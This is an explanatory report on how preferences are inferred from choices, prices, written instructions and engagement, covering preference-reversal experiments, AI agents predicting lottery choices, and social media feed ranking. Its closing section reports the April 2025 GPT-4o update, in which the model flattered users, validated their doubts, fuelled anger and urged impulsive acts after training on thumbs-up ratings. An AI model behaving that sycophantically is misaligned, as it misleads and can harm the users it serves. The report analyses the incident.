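| Opposite reversals, as a share of choices of the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

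In the first experiment, people put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases, so a program could predict most price rankings by always guessing the long shot. But people chose the bet they had priced higher only 54% of the time. A program that had learned only their price rankings, even perfectly, would therefore predict their choices barely better than a coin toss. It would do much better if it were trained on both choices and prices and its input specified which one to predict, because nearly all the reversals go in the same direction.

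Careless answers can't explain the pattern. Suppose a proportion p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and people make occasional mistakes in choosing and in pricing, at any two rates. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.32, depending on the experiment, to fit the results of their three experiments. That is impossible, since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. People in the first experiment also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

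Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people focus on different features of a bet when pricing it than when choosing between bets. To name a price, people start from the prize, which is already an amount of money, and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A 35-in-36 chance of 400 points needs hardly any adjustment, but an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 needs a very large one. In the first experiment, people's selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the expected value. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people can compare the bets' odds and losses directly.

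The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets with varying prizes and losses, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot above the safer bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize didn't affect how many chose it. Losses strongly affected choices but not prices. More recent eye-tracking work also fits this account, because people look more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding.

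### Economists try to explain it away

Economists had reasons to doubt these results. Most participants had played for imaginary money, and people used to haggling may ask for more than they would accept. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid some participants according to their decisions, and asked some what sum of money would be exactly as good as the bet, without mentioning selling. They also considered whether participants had distrusted the earlier experimenters for being psychologists.

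Collins and James (2015) note in their review of the debate that the reversals persisted through all these changes. Real money seemed to make them more common, though this depends on how one counts them. Experience with gambling did not eliminate them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, including for bets that lose money on average.

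Practice in a market did reduce reversals. In 1996 Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people state their prices in repeated auctions, with feedback after each round. Reversals appeared in the first round as usual, but after several more rounds they were less common, and the remaining inconsistencies no longer went mainly in one direction. People may have worked out what the bets were worth to them. But bidders also learn the going price from an auction, and they may simply have moved towards it.

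### What people say, pay and feel

People also say they would pay more for things than they do pay when the money is real, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) compiled 462 comparisons of stated and real payments from 87 studies. On average, the stated amount was 2.11 times the real payment, but a few very large ratios inflate that figure, and the median was 1.41.

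Researchers can avoid some of this by warning people that survey respondents tend to exaggerate, or by counting a "yes" only from those who say they are certain. Atozou and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.08 in comparisons that used such a technique and 1.58 in those that did not. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and also found that both techniques help.

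The bias is smaller for ordinary shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put it at 21% on average. Estimates were about 10 percentage points worse when researchers worked out a price from a series of imaginary choices between products than when they asked for it directly, although marketing textbooks recommend using choices. Penn and Hu, however, found that choice experiments reduce the bias, in a collection that covered environmental and medical studies as well as marketing. So it's unclear whether choosing is more reliable than pricing when no money changes hands.

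Hypothetical bias is a gap between stated preferences and decision utility. It can distort a system's ranking of options because its size varies between products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more of it for expensive products and for specialty goods, so a system trained on stated prices would tend to overestimate how much people want luxuries. If everybody overstated everything by 41%, the ranking would still be right, and the system could correct the prices by dividing them by 1.41. Experiments in which imaginary and real stakes produce the same average can also mislead. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that the stakes may still alter how much people respond to whatever the experimenter is varying.

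A different problem arises when people put a price on something they will never own or use. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls how much they would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

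Exxon paid for the study after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when the company expected the government to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage. The researchers say Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or methods. Their questionnaire also described the three totals as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to those percentages might reasonably see little difference between the totals.

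Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames results like this on poor survey design. (Carson had helped run a survey of the spill's damage for the State of Alaska, on the other side of the dispute.) He counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, and concludes that well-designed surveys usually avoid the problem. He also rechecks a famous claim by Kahneman, that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson reads the amounts off Kahneman's graph and finds that they would pay 50% more.

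These tests check only whether people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. Carson himself says that they don't show how much more people ought to pay, and a group that offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $100 to save 200,000 could pass. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that respondents are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing. If so, $80 might accurately predict what someone would donate, and so be a good measure of the decision utility of donating, but it would be a very poor measure of how much they care about each bird. A system that used it to choose between two rescue programmes could pick the one that saves a hundredth as many birds.

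In the cold-water experiment, decision utility differed from experienced utility. The long trial added 30 seconds to the short one, and these were still unpleasant because the water warmed only from 14°C to 15°C. Even so, 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat the long trial.

Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6. Adding up the discomfort second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long trial leaves the better memory. A system could learn this rule and predict the choice correctly. To decide which trial to give someone, its designers would also have to decide whether the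 memory or the 30 extra seconds of discomfort matters more, which they can't determine from the choice data.

### Are preferences made up or discovered?

Slovic concluded from reversals and similar findings that people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked, using whatever strategy suits the question. *Constructive Alignment* accepts this view and describes elicitation as an intervention in how people form preferences, since choosing, rating and pricing can each produce a different answer. On this account, there is no fact about which of the two bets the student preferred before he had to choose or set a price.

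Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the reversals, later proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. In his account, people have consistent preferences but don't yet know how to act on them in an unfamiliar situation, and their first answers are impulsive. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. Reversals fade in repeated auctions, as he would expect. The hypothesis is less useful for decisions that people make only once or twice, such as whether to emigrate, because they don't get to practise them.

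In papers from the late 2000s, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set aside the psychological question and proposed a way to judge what is good for people from their choices alone, even when those choices conflict. Roughly, option A counts as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available, however they are presented. If the presentation changes the choice, the method leaves the two options unranked. An analyst may discard a choice in order to rank them, but only with independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

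Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews show how this would work. One participant set a high price on a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning, and defended the price by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out the odds, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". That is good evidence of a mistake, so Bernheim and Rangel's analyst could discard the price and keep the choice. Another participant said that a bet's worth to him changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". He hadn't misunderstood anything, so the analyst would have no grounds to prefer either answer, and a system that learned from him would have to treat the two bets as unranked.

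The interviews also offer some evidence on whether people have a preference to discover. The experimenter explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 people who had played for real stakes, and urged them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could drain their points. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Plott could interpret this as nine of the eleven recognising an error once they understood it, while Slovic could argue that they built a new preference under pressure, since the experimenter became more directive whenever somebody resisted. It would help to know whether different people who give the same initial answers and hear a neutral explanation settle on the same bet each time they face the problem afresh.

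The dispute hardly matters for predicting answers, but it matters for a system that learns from one kind of answer and acts in a different situation, because the system assumes that something stable carries over.

### Treating inconsistency as noisy perception

If people have stable preferences, a model of how they misperceive their options might recover those preferences from inconsistent choices. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tried this in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024) for context effects, in which an extra option changes how people choose between two others.

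Suppose you can choose between bet A, an 80% chance of £10, and bet B, a 40% chance of £20. Both pay £8 on average. A third option, bet D, is then added, with a 35% chance of £18. Almost nobody takes D, because B has a higher chance of winning and a larger prize. Compared with A, D has a larger prize but a lower chance of winning. In experiments with options like these, adding D makes people more likely to choose B.

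The logistic model from the start of this report can't represent that, because it makes the odds of choosing B over A depend only on the utilities of A and B. If 40% of people choose A, 55% choose B and 5% choose D, fitting the model gives B a utility ln(55/40), or about 0.32, higher than A's, even if people split evenly between A and B when D is absent. A system trained on many such menus would overestimate how much people care about large prizes.

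De Peuter and colleagues build on an earlier theory by Andrew Howes and others, in which the effect of D is a sensible response to uncertainty. A person has a true utility for each option but doesn't know it exactly. She has a rough overall impression of each option, which equals its true utility plus random error. She can also compare options on single features, such as which bet has the larger prize, and is right most of the time. She combines the impressions and comparisons into a best estimate of each option's utility and chooses the option with the highest estimate.

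D then helps B because learning that B beats D raises her estimate of B. At one extreme, her overall impressions are useless and this comparison is all she knows. If utilities follow a bell curve, the better of two random options is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so that is her best estimate for B. Her best estimate for A, about which she has learned nothing, is the mean, so she chooses B. At the other extreme, she can work out every utility exactly, so she learns nothing from the comparison and D has no effect on her choice. Real people are somewhere in between, and the size of the effect shows how noisy their impressions are.

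Fitting this theory to data is hard because nobody can observe a person's impressions. A computer has to average over all the impressions she might have had and work out her best estimates for each one. De Peuter and colleagues made this fast enough to be useful by training two neural networks on simulated choosers. The first turns impressions into estimated utilities, and the second predicts choices directly from the options, the person's utility function and the amount of noise. The researchers could then adjust the utility function and the noise together until the predictions matched people's real choices.

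The new model was compared with the logistic model and others on four sets of human choices. Each model received a penalty for every new choice, and the penalty was larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. On hotel choices, the total penalty was 573 for the logistic model and 536 for the new model. On judgements of which rental property was the best value, it fell from 103,669 to 100,450, and to 99,147 with an extension that lets one feature change the weight of another. These reductions are about 3% to 6%, so the logistic model predicted these choices almost as well. On choices between cars, a simpler model that learns context effects from the data, without a theory of what causes them, did slightly better than the new model.

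The gain was much larger when the researchers checked the inferred utilities themselves. In one dataset, people chose the more compact of two voting districts, and small groups separately ranked larger sets of districts. The researchers used each model to infer a utility function from the pairwise choices, then used that function to rank the same sets. The logistic model's ranking agreed with the groups' on about 58% of pairs of districts, the simpler rival's on 64% and the noisy-perception model's on 81%. Yet the simpler rival predicted the pairwise choices better than the basic noisy-perception model did. The model that best predicts someone's choices in one format may therefore not best recover the underlying preference, which a system needs to act in new situations.

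That result comes from only six sets of districts, and the researchers had to constrain the models' noise and context terms to get sensible utilities. Judging compactness is also more a matter of perception than of taste, since living in a compact district doesn't make anyone better off, so a noisy-perception model should do especially well on this task. The property data have a similar limitation, because people judged value for money using their own earlier estimates of what each property was worth.

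The most promising finding for practical use is that the noisy-perception model learns quickly. For 75 people from the property study, the researchers used each model to select 25 of the person's recorded choices to learn from. From the first choice onwards, the noisy-perception model predicted the person's remaining choices better than its rivals did, because it had a theory of context effects built in. De Peuter and colleagues also report good results in designing car parts, drainage networks and chemical syntheses. But the designers in those tests were simulations that followed the model's own rules, so these results show that the method works if the theory is true.

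Nobody has yet used the model to train a chatbot. De Peuter and colleagues say that it would first need to include how raters read and interpret long answers. The model also applies only to choices, so it cannot explain why the student asked 550 points for a bet that he had turned down three times. To explain that, it would also need to describe how people convert a bet into a price, including their habit of starting from the prize and adjusting too little.

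## Telling an AI agent what you want, or showing it

An AI agent that buys things or makes investments for someone needs to know what that person wants. People can tell it in writing, but they leave things out. A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover, because she didn't think to rule it out. Ellis and Huang (2026), who give this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an agent does better if it sees some of the person's past choices instead of written instructions.

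### Thirteen choices and a set of instructions

In the study, 267 adults in the United States each answered 13 questions, each a choice between two lotteries. Two questions were easy, because one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, mostly because the two lotteries paid similar amounts on average. The other six tested for well-known violations of expected utility theory, the theory that people choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent, describing how they liked to choose between lotteries. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing.

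Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the person's choices and another copy the person's instructions. Both copies had to predict 13 new choices by the same person, who made them without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents.

Everyone received $5 and a bonus. To set the bonus, the researchers randomly drew one of four sets of 13 decisions: the person's own new choices, those of the agent that had seen the earlier choices, those of the agent with the instructions, or those of whichever agent the person had decided to rely on. They then drew one decision from that set and played the chosen lottery for real money.

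| Information used to predict the new choices | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's instructions and choices | 72% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's choices | 74% |
| The person's choices, in a standard economic model | 75% |

The agent given the choices was right more often than the agent given the instructions, by 3 percentage points, or less than half a question in 13. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent given the choices was right on 99% of the easy questions, against 95% for the other agent, and on 70% of the questions that tested for violations, against 66%. On the hard questions it was right 69% of the time, against 67%, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

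The economic model summarises each person in two numbers, one for how much they dislike risk and one for how consistently they choose. Suppose the choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Someone indifferent to risk would take the gamble, which is worth $3,200 on average. Most participants were moderately risk-averse. For a typical one of these, the utility of a sum of money was roughly the amount raised to the power 0.66, which makes the gamble worth about as much as a certain $2,850, slightly less than the $3,000 on offer. Given the same choices, the economic model and Claude had statistically indistinguishable accuracy, so Claude's main advantage here is that it can also read instructions.

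### Why the instructions did worse

The agents had little trouble following instructions, but the instructions left out much of what people's choices revealed. When Ellis and Huang used each person's instructions to predict the choices that person had made just before writing them, only 70% of the predictions were correct. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices correctly predicted 80% of them. They also predicted 73% of the new choices, which closes most of the gap between people's own instructions and their choices.

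A replication with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also suggests that the difficulty is in writing the instructions. GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of the new choices from earlier choices and 72% from people's instructions. It did no better with instructions it wrote itself, predicting 71%, but with Claude's instructions it predicted 74%.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it difficult to articulate their preferences, but some may not have tried very hard. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and people had little financial reason to write more. If better instructions had corrected one of the agent's 13 decisions, this would have changed which lottery determined the bonus only one time in 52, or one time in 26 for someone who had decided to rely on that agent.

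### Choices that expected utility forbids

The advantage of choices was largest for people who violated expected utility theory most often. The classic example of a violation is the common-ratio effect, which McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. Ellis and Huang used their framework for these questions. In the choice above, between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, many people take the certain $3,000. But when both probabilities are divided by four, leaving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, many people switch to the chance of $4,000.

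No utility function allows both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and the second that

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

The common-consequence effect, which the economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953, is similar. People choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options leaves a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility theory, this can't change anyone's preference, because both options lose the same thing. But many people who would take the certain million switch to the 10% chance of $5 million.

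Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible switches each person made, including switches in the opposite direction. A quarter of people made none, and 23% made three or four. For people who made none, accuracy was 78% with choices and 77% with instructions. For people who made all four, the estimates were 67% with choices and 61% with instructions. The evidence that this gap widens with more switches was weak for Claude but strong for GPT-5.4, where the advantage of choices grew by 3 percentage points with each additional switch.

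Claude probably learned mainly how much risk each person would accept, not each person's particular violations. The economic model can treat a violation only as an error, yet it predicted 72% of the answers to these six questions, compared with 70% for Claude with choices.

### Preference or noise?

Some of the switches may come from noise rather than people's preferences. In the logistic model from the start of this report, suppose that the certain $3,000 has 1 unit more expected utility than the gamble, so people choose it 73% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four divides the difference in expected utility by four, to 0.25, and people then choose the $3,000 option only 56% of the time. If their errors on the two questions are independent, 32% of people will make the common-ratio switch and 15% the reverse, although nobody's utility function has changed.

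McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. They asked 900 people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that valuations can be biased too. They propose a stricter test for choices, which counts an effect only if the option most people choose changes between the two questions. The example above would fail this test, because most people choose the $3,000 both times. An earlier survey found evidence of the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. Under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

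So the effect is probably real, at least for probabilities like those in the classic example, but noise inflates it. McGranaghan and colleagues measured the same valuations more than once in a 2026 experiment with 2,102 people, and estimated that about half of the variation reflected real differences in preference. The people who switched most in Ellis and Huang's experiment may therefore include many who chose erratically, which would explain why both agents predicted them badly. It would not obviously explain why the agent given instructions lost more accuracy than the agent shown choices, since erratic choices are also a poor guide to what someone will choose next.

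### Which agent people trust

Before making the new choices, people decided which agent to rely on, and 59% picked the one that would see their choices. 85% picked an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, but these expectations were often wrong. Among people for whom one agent did better, only 56% had picked it, which is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.133).

That finding may understate how well people judge the agents. The agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so which one was more accurate depended heavily on luck. Someone who correctly believed that choices usually work better would still often have picked the less accurate agent.

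Giving Claude both the choices and the instructions lowered its accuracy to 72%, from 74% with the choices alone. When the two sources led to different predictions, Claude sided with the instructions 66% of the time, although the prediction from the choices was right in about 56% of these cases. That figure follows from the 3-point gap in overall accuracy between choices alone and instructions alone, because exactly one prediction must be right in each disagreement. Asked to resolve the same disagreements, GPT-5.4 sided with the choices 60% of the time and was right in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for Claude. That is slightly better than always siding with the choices, so the instructions may contain a little information that the choices lack. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more weight to what users say they want, though a comparison of two commercial models can't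 establish this.

### How much the result depends on the test

Personal information improved Claude's predictions by at most 9 percentage points, or slightly more than one question in 13. The gain might be smaller compared with always naming the more popular lottery. That rule would be right at least as often as the agent with no personal information, because no other fixed set of answers can match more people's choices. The highest possible accuracy, however, is well below 100%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite several experiments in which people chose differently when they faced the same question again, sometimes very soon afterwards. Ellis and Huang took most of their hard questions from one of these experiments, by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva.

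The test also favours past choices over written instructions, because most of the new questions were slightly altered versions of the old ones. An agent that had seen the old answers could often do well by repeating them. Written instructions should be more useful when the new decisions are unlike the old ones. For example, someone might be saving for a deposit and unable to afford to lose money this year. She could write that in one sentence, but an agent that knows only which lotteries she picked has no way to tell.

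Second, Ellis and Huang treat the later choices as the truth about what people want. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment" and then, when tired, chooses a safer lottery that pays less on average. An agent that follows her instructions is scored as wrong on that question, even if she would regret her choice. Preference reversals show that the act of choosing introduces its own biases, and an agent trained on choices will reproduce those biases and be scored as correct.

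Researchers can't easily correct for this by removing the mistaken choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to identify choices that people could improve on: looking for specific misconceptions, measuring how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively wrong. For risky choices, the three methods identified different choices as improvable and led to different conclusions about which risk preferences are legitimate.

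Ellis and Huang's result is therefore about predicting what people will choose in a setting where there is little reason for stated and revealed preferences to conflict. They point out that lotteries of this kind don't involve the pull of immediate rewards or the wish to look good to others. Where those influences matter, as on social media, past choices can be a much worse guide to what people want.

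### Other experiments with instructions

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found a gap of similar size in a different domain. They asked 50 people to make a total of 750 comparisons between situations in which an AI might offer to help them write. The effort that the writing would take strongly influenced people's choices and urgency barely affected them, yet people ranked urgency as the most important factor. A system built on what people said mattered predicted 57.7% of choices, and one built on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. However, this study also treated people's choices as the correct measure of what they wanted.

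Imas, Lee and Misra avoided that difficulty in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving everybody the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents won a larger share, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

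Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, even though differences in taste should not have mattered. The text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Their measure also includes bargaining skill, since a person can describe the goal perfectly and still recommend a poor opening offer. Even so, some people who know exactly what they want evidently have trouble writing instructions for an agent.

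Clear instructions can also fail if the agent doesn't follow them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

An agent's designers can also spare people from writing the instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where AI agents traded people's belongings, Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that an AI system could also draft the instructions from someone's past choices and let the person correct the draft. She could add the deposit she is saving for and remove any habit she doesn't want the agent to copy.

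## Social media feeds and chatbots: learning from clicks and approval

Social media companies observe more human choices than any laboratory could. When someone opens Facebook or X, a program decides which of thousands of posts to show first, mostly by predicting engagement. Engagement is anything the person does with a post, such as liking it, replying or lingering on it. To score a post, the program typically multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photo of a friend's baby, with a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.5. An insulting post about the reader's home town, with no chance of a like and a 6% chance of an angry reply, scores 0.6, so the program shows it first.

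A program like this treats engagement as a revealed preference, but the same action can mean opposite things. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) gives the example of comments, which people leave on posts they like and on posts they dislike.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter (now X) chose for them. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects people's own choices about whom to follow, without any ranking.

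Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and whether the tweet made them think better or worse of people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

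The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. About 11.6% of the algorithm's selections expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 8.5% of the chronological tweets. The algorithm's selections made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and angrier, though slightly happier.

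To measure satisfaction, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see each tweet, and scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. The algorithmic and chronological feeds both averaged just over 0.5, so people wanted to see most of the tweets in each. The algorithm's tweets scored 0.02 higher than the chronological feed's overall, but its political tweets scored 0.065 lower, as if one in 15 had gone from a yes to indifference.

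These differences are small, and the algorithm clearly wasn't filling feeds with tweets that people hated. But it had a large effect on behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Measured by usage, the algorithm was a great improvement over no ranking, even though people's ratings were hardly any better.

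Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch between the feed and users' general values. They surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with.

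### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person rated highest on the last question, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own selection, these tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile, and they made readers happier.

However, the simulated feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, apparently because people dislike insults mainly when their own side is the target. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a more pleasant feed that exposes them to fewer opposing views. The researchers avoided most of this side effect by breaking ties in favour of tweets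 without hostility, which suggests a small adjustment might be enough.

The simulation may also exaggerate the problem, because it had only 20 tweets to choose from and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Some people might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but few such tweets may have been available. The simulation also had an advantage over a real feed, because it ranked tweets by answers people had already given. A real feed would have to predict users' answers for posts they hadn't been asked about.

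### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use an analogy to explain why people might spend so long on things that they don't rate more highly. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, they compare a social media platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Even a well-meaning host who goes only by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

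Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. For example, if a woman is watching short videos on her phone and one hooks her impulsive self, she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that she may get hooked.

Each video is worth v to her reflective self while she is still interested, and W is what she could have got from spending the time on something else. After each video, she is still interested with probability q, and the video has hooked her impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

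On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before losing interest, and each gives her a net value of v − W. She may then be unable to stop. She watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, which are worth nothing to her reflective self and each cost her W in lost time. Adding the two phases together gives:

Average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

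The table shows what happens if v is 3 and W is 1.

| | q | p | Videos watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks her | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish videos | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish videos | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| The most she will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Videos that hold her interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Over the first four rows, she watches more videos but gets less from them. If p rises above 0.8, she stops opening the app because her reflective self expects to lose from every visit. A company that made its videos steadily more moreish would see her sessions grow from two videos to six before she suddenly stopped using the app.

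She watches five videos on average in both the third row and the last, but they are worth ten times as much to her in the last. The company can't tell from her average session length which situation she is in. This is an example of a general limit on inferring goals from behaviour. Engagement can mislead even if she has no impulsive self. Someone with a dripping tap may spend longer on a ten-part plumbing course than on one short video that explains the repair, and get less out of it.

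### Telling the two cases apart

The company could ask her after each session how worthwhile it was. Under the formulas in the third row of the table, sessions of three videos are worth about 2.2 to her on average and sessions of ten about −1.5, because a very long session usually means that she got hooked. In the last row, every extra video adds 2, so a session of ten is worth 20. Even a small survey could show whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. The company could also ask how many videos she had meant to watch. Her answers would average two in the third row and five in the last.

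Some kinds of behaviour can also help identify moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break into the feed, which gives the reflective self a chance to take over. If many people leave at the break, the videos were probably moreish. Another warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people visit. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

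More time on a platform isn't always a bad sign. *SwitchTube* (2026), a field experiment with YouTube users, compared a mode that leads with search to one that leads with recommendations. It reports that people spent somewhat longer in the search mode, a median of 145 minutes against 117, and rated it higher for satisfaction, sense of control and fit with their goals.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones and give the impulsive self's enjoyment no value in itself. The model doesn't easily fit someone who plans an evening of lectures, watches comedy instead and is glad of it the next morning. A considered judgement can also be a poor guide to experience, as in the cold-water experiment.

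### The update that made GPT-4o flattering

Chatbot companies also learn from their users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users can rate any ChatGPT answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score highly, but it combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings can favour agreeable answers,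 so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

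The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on these ratings will learn to flatter, and a trial that counts them will record the flattery as an improvement. The trial also measured side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but these can also favour answers that are pleasant at the time.

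By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first post on the episode, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

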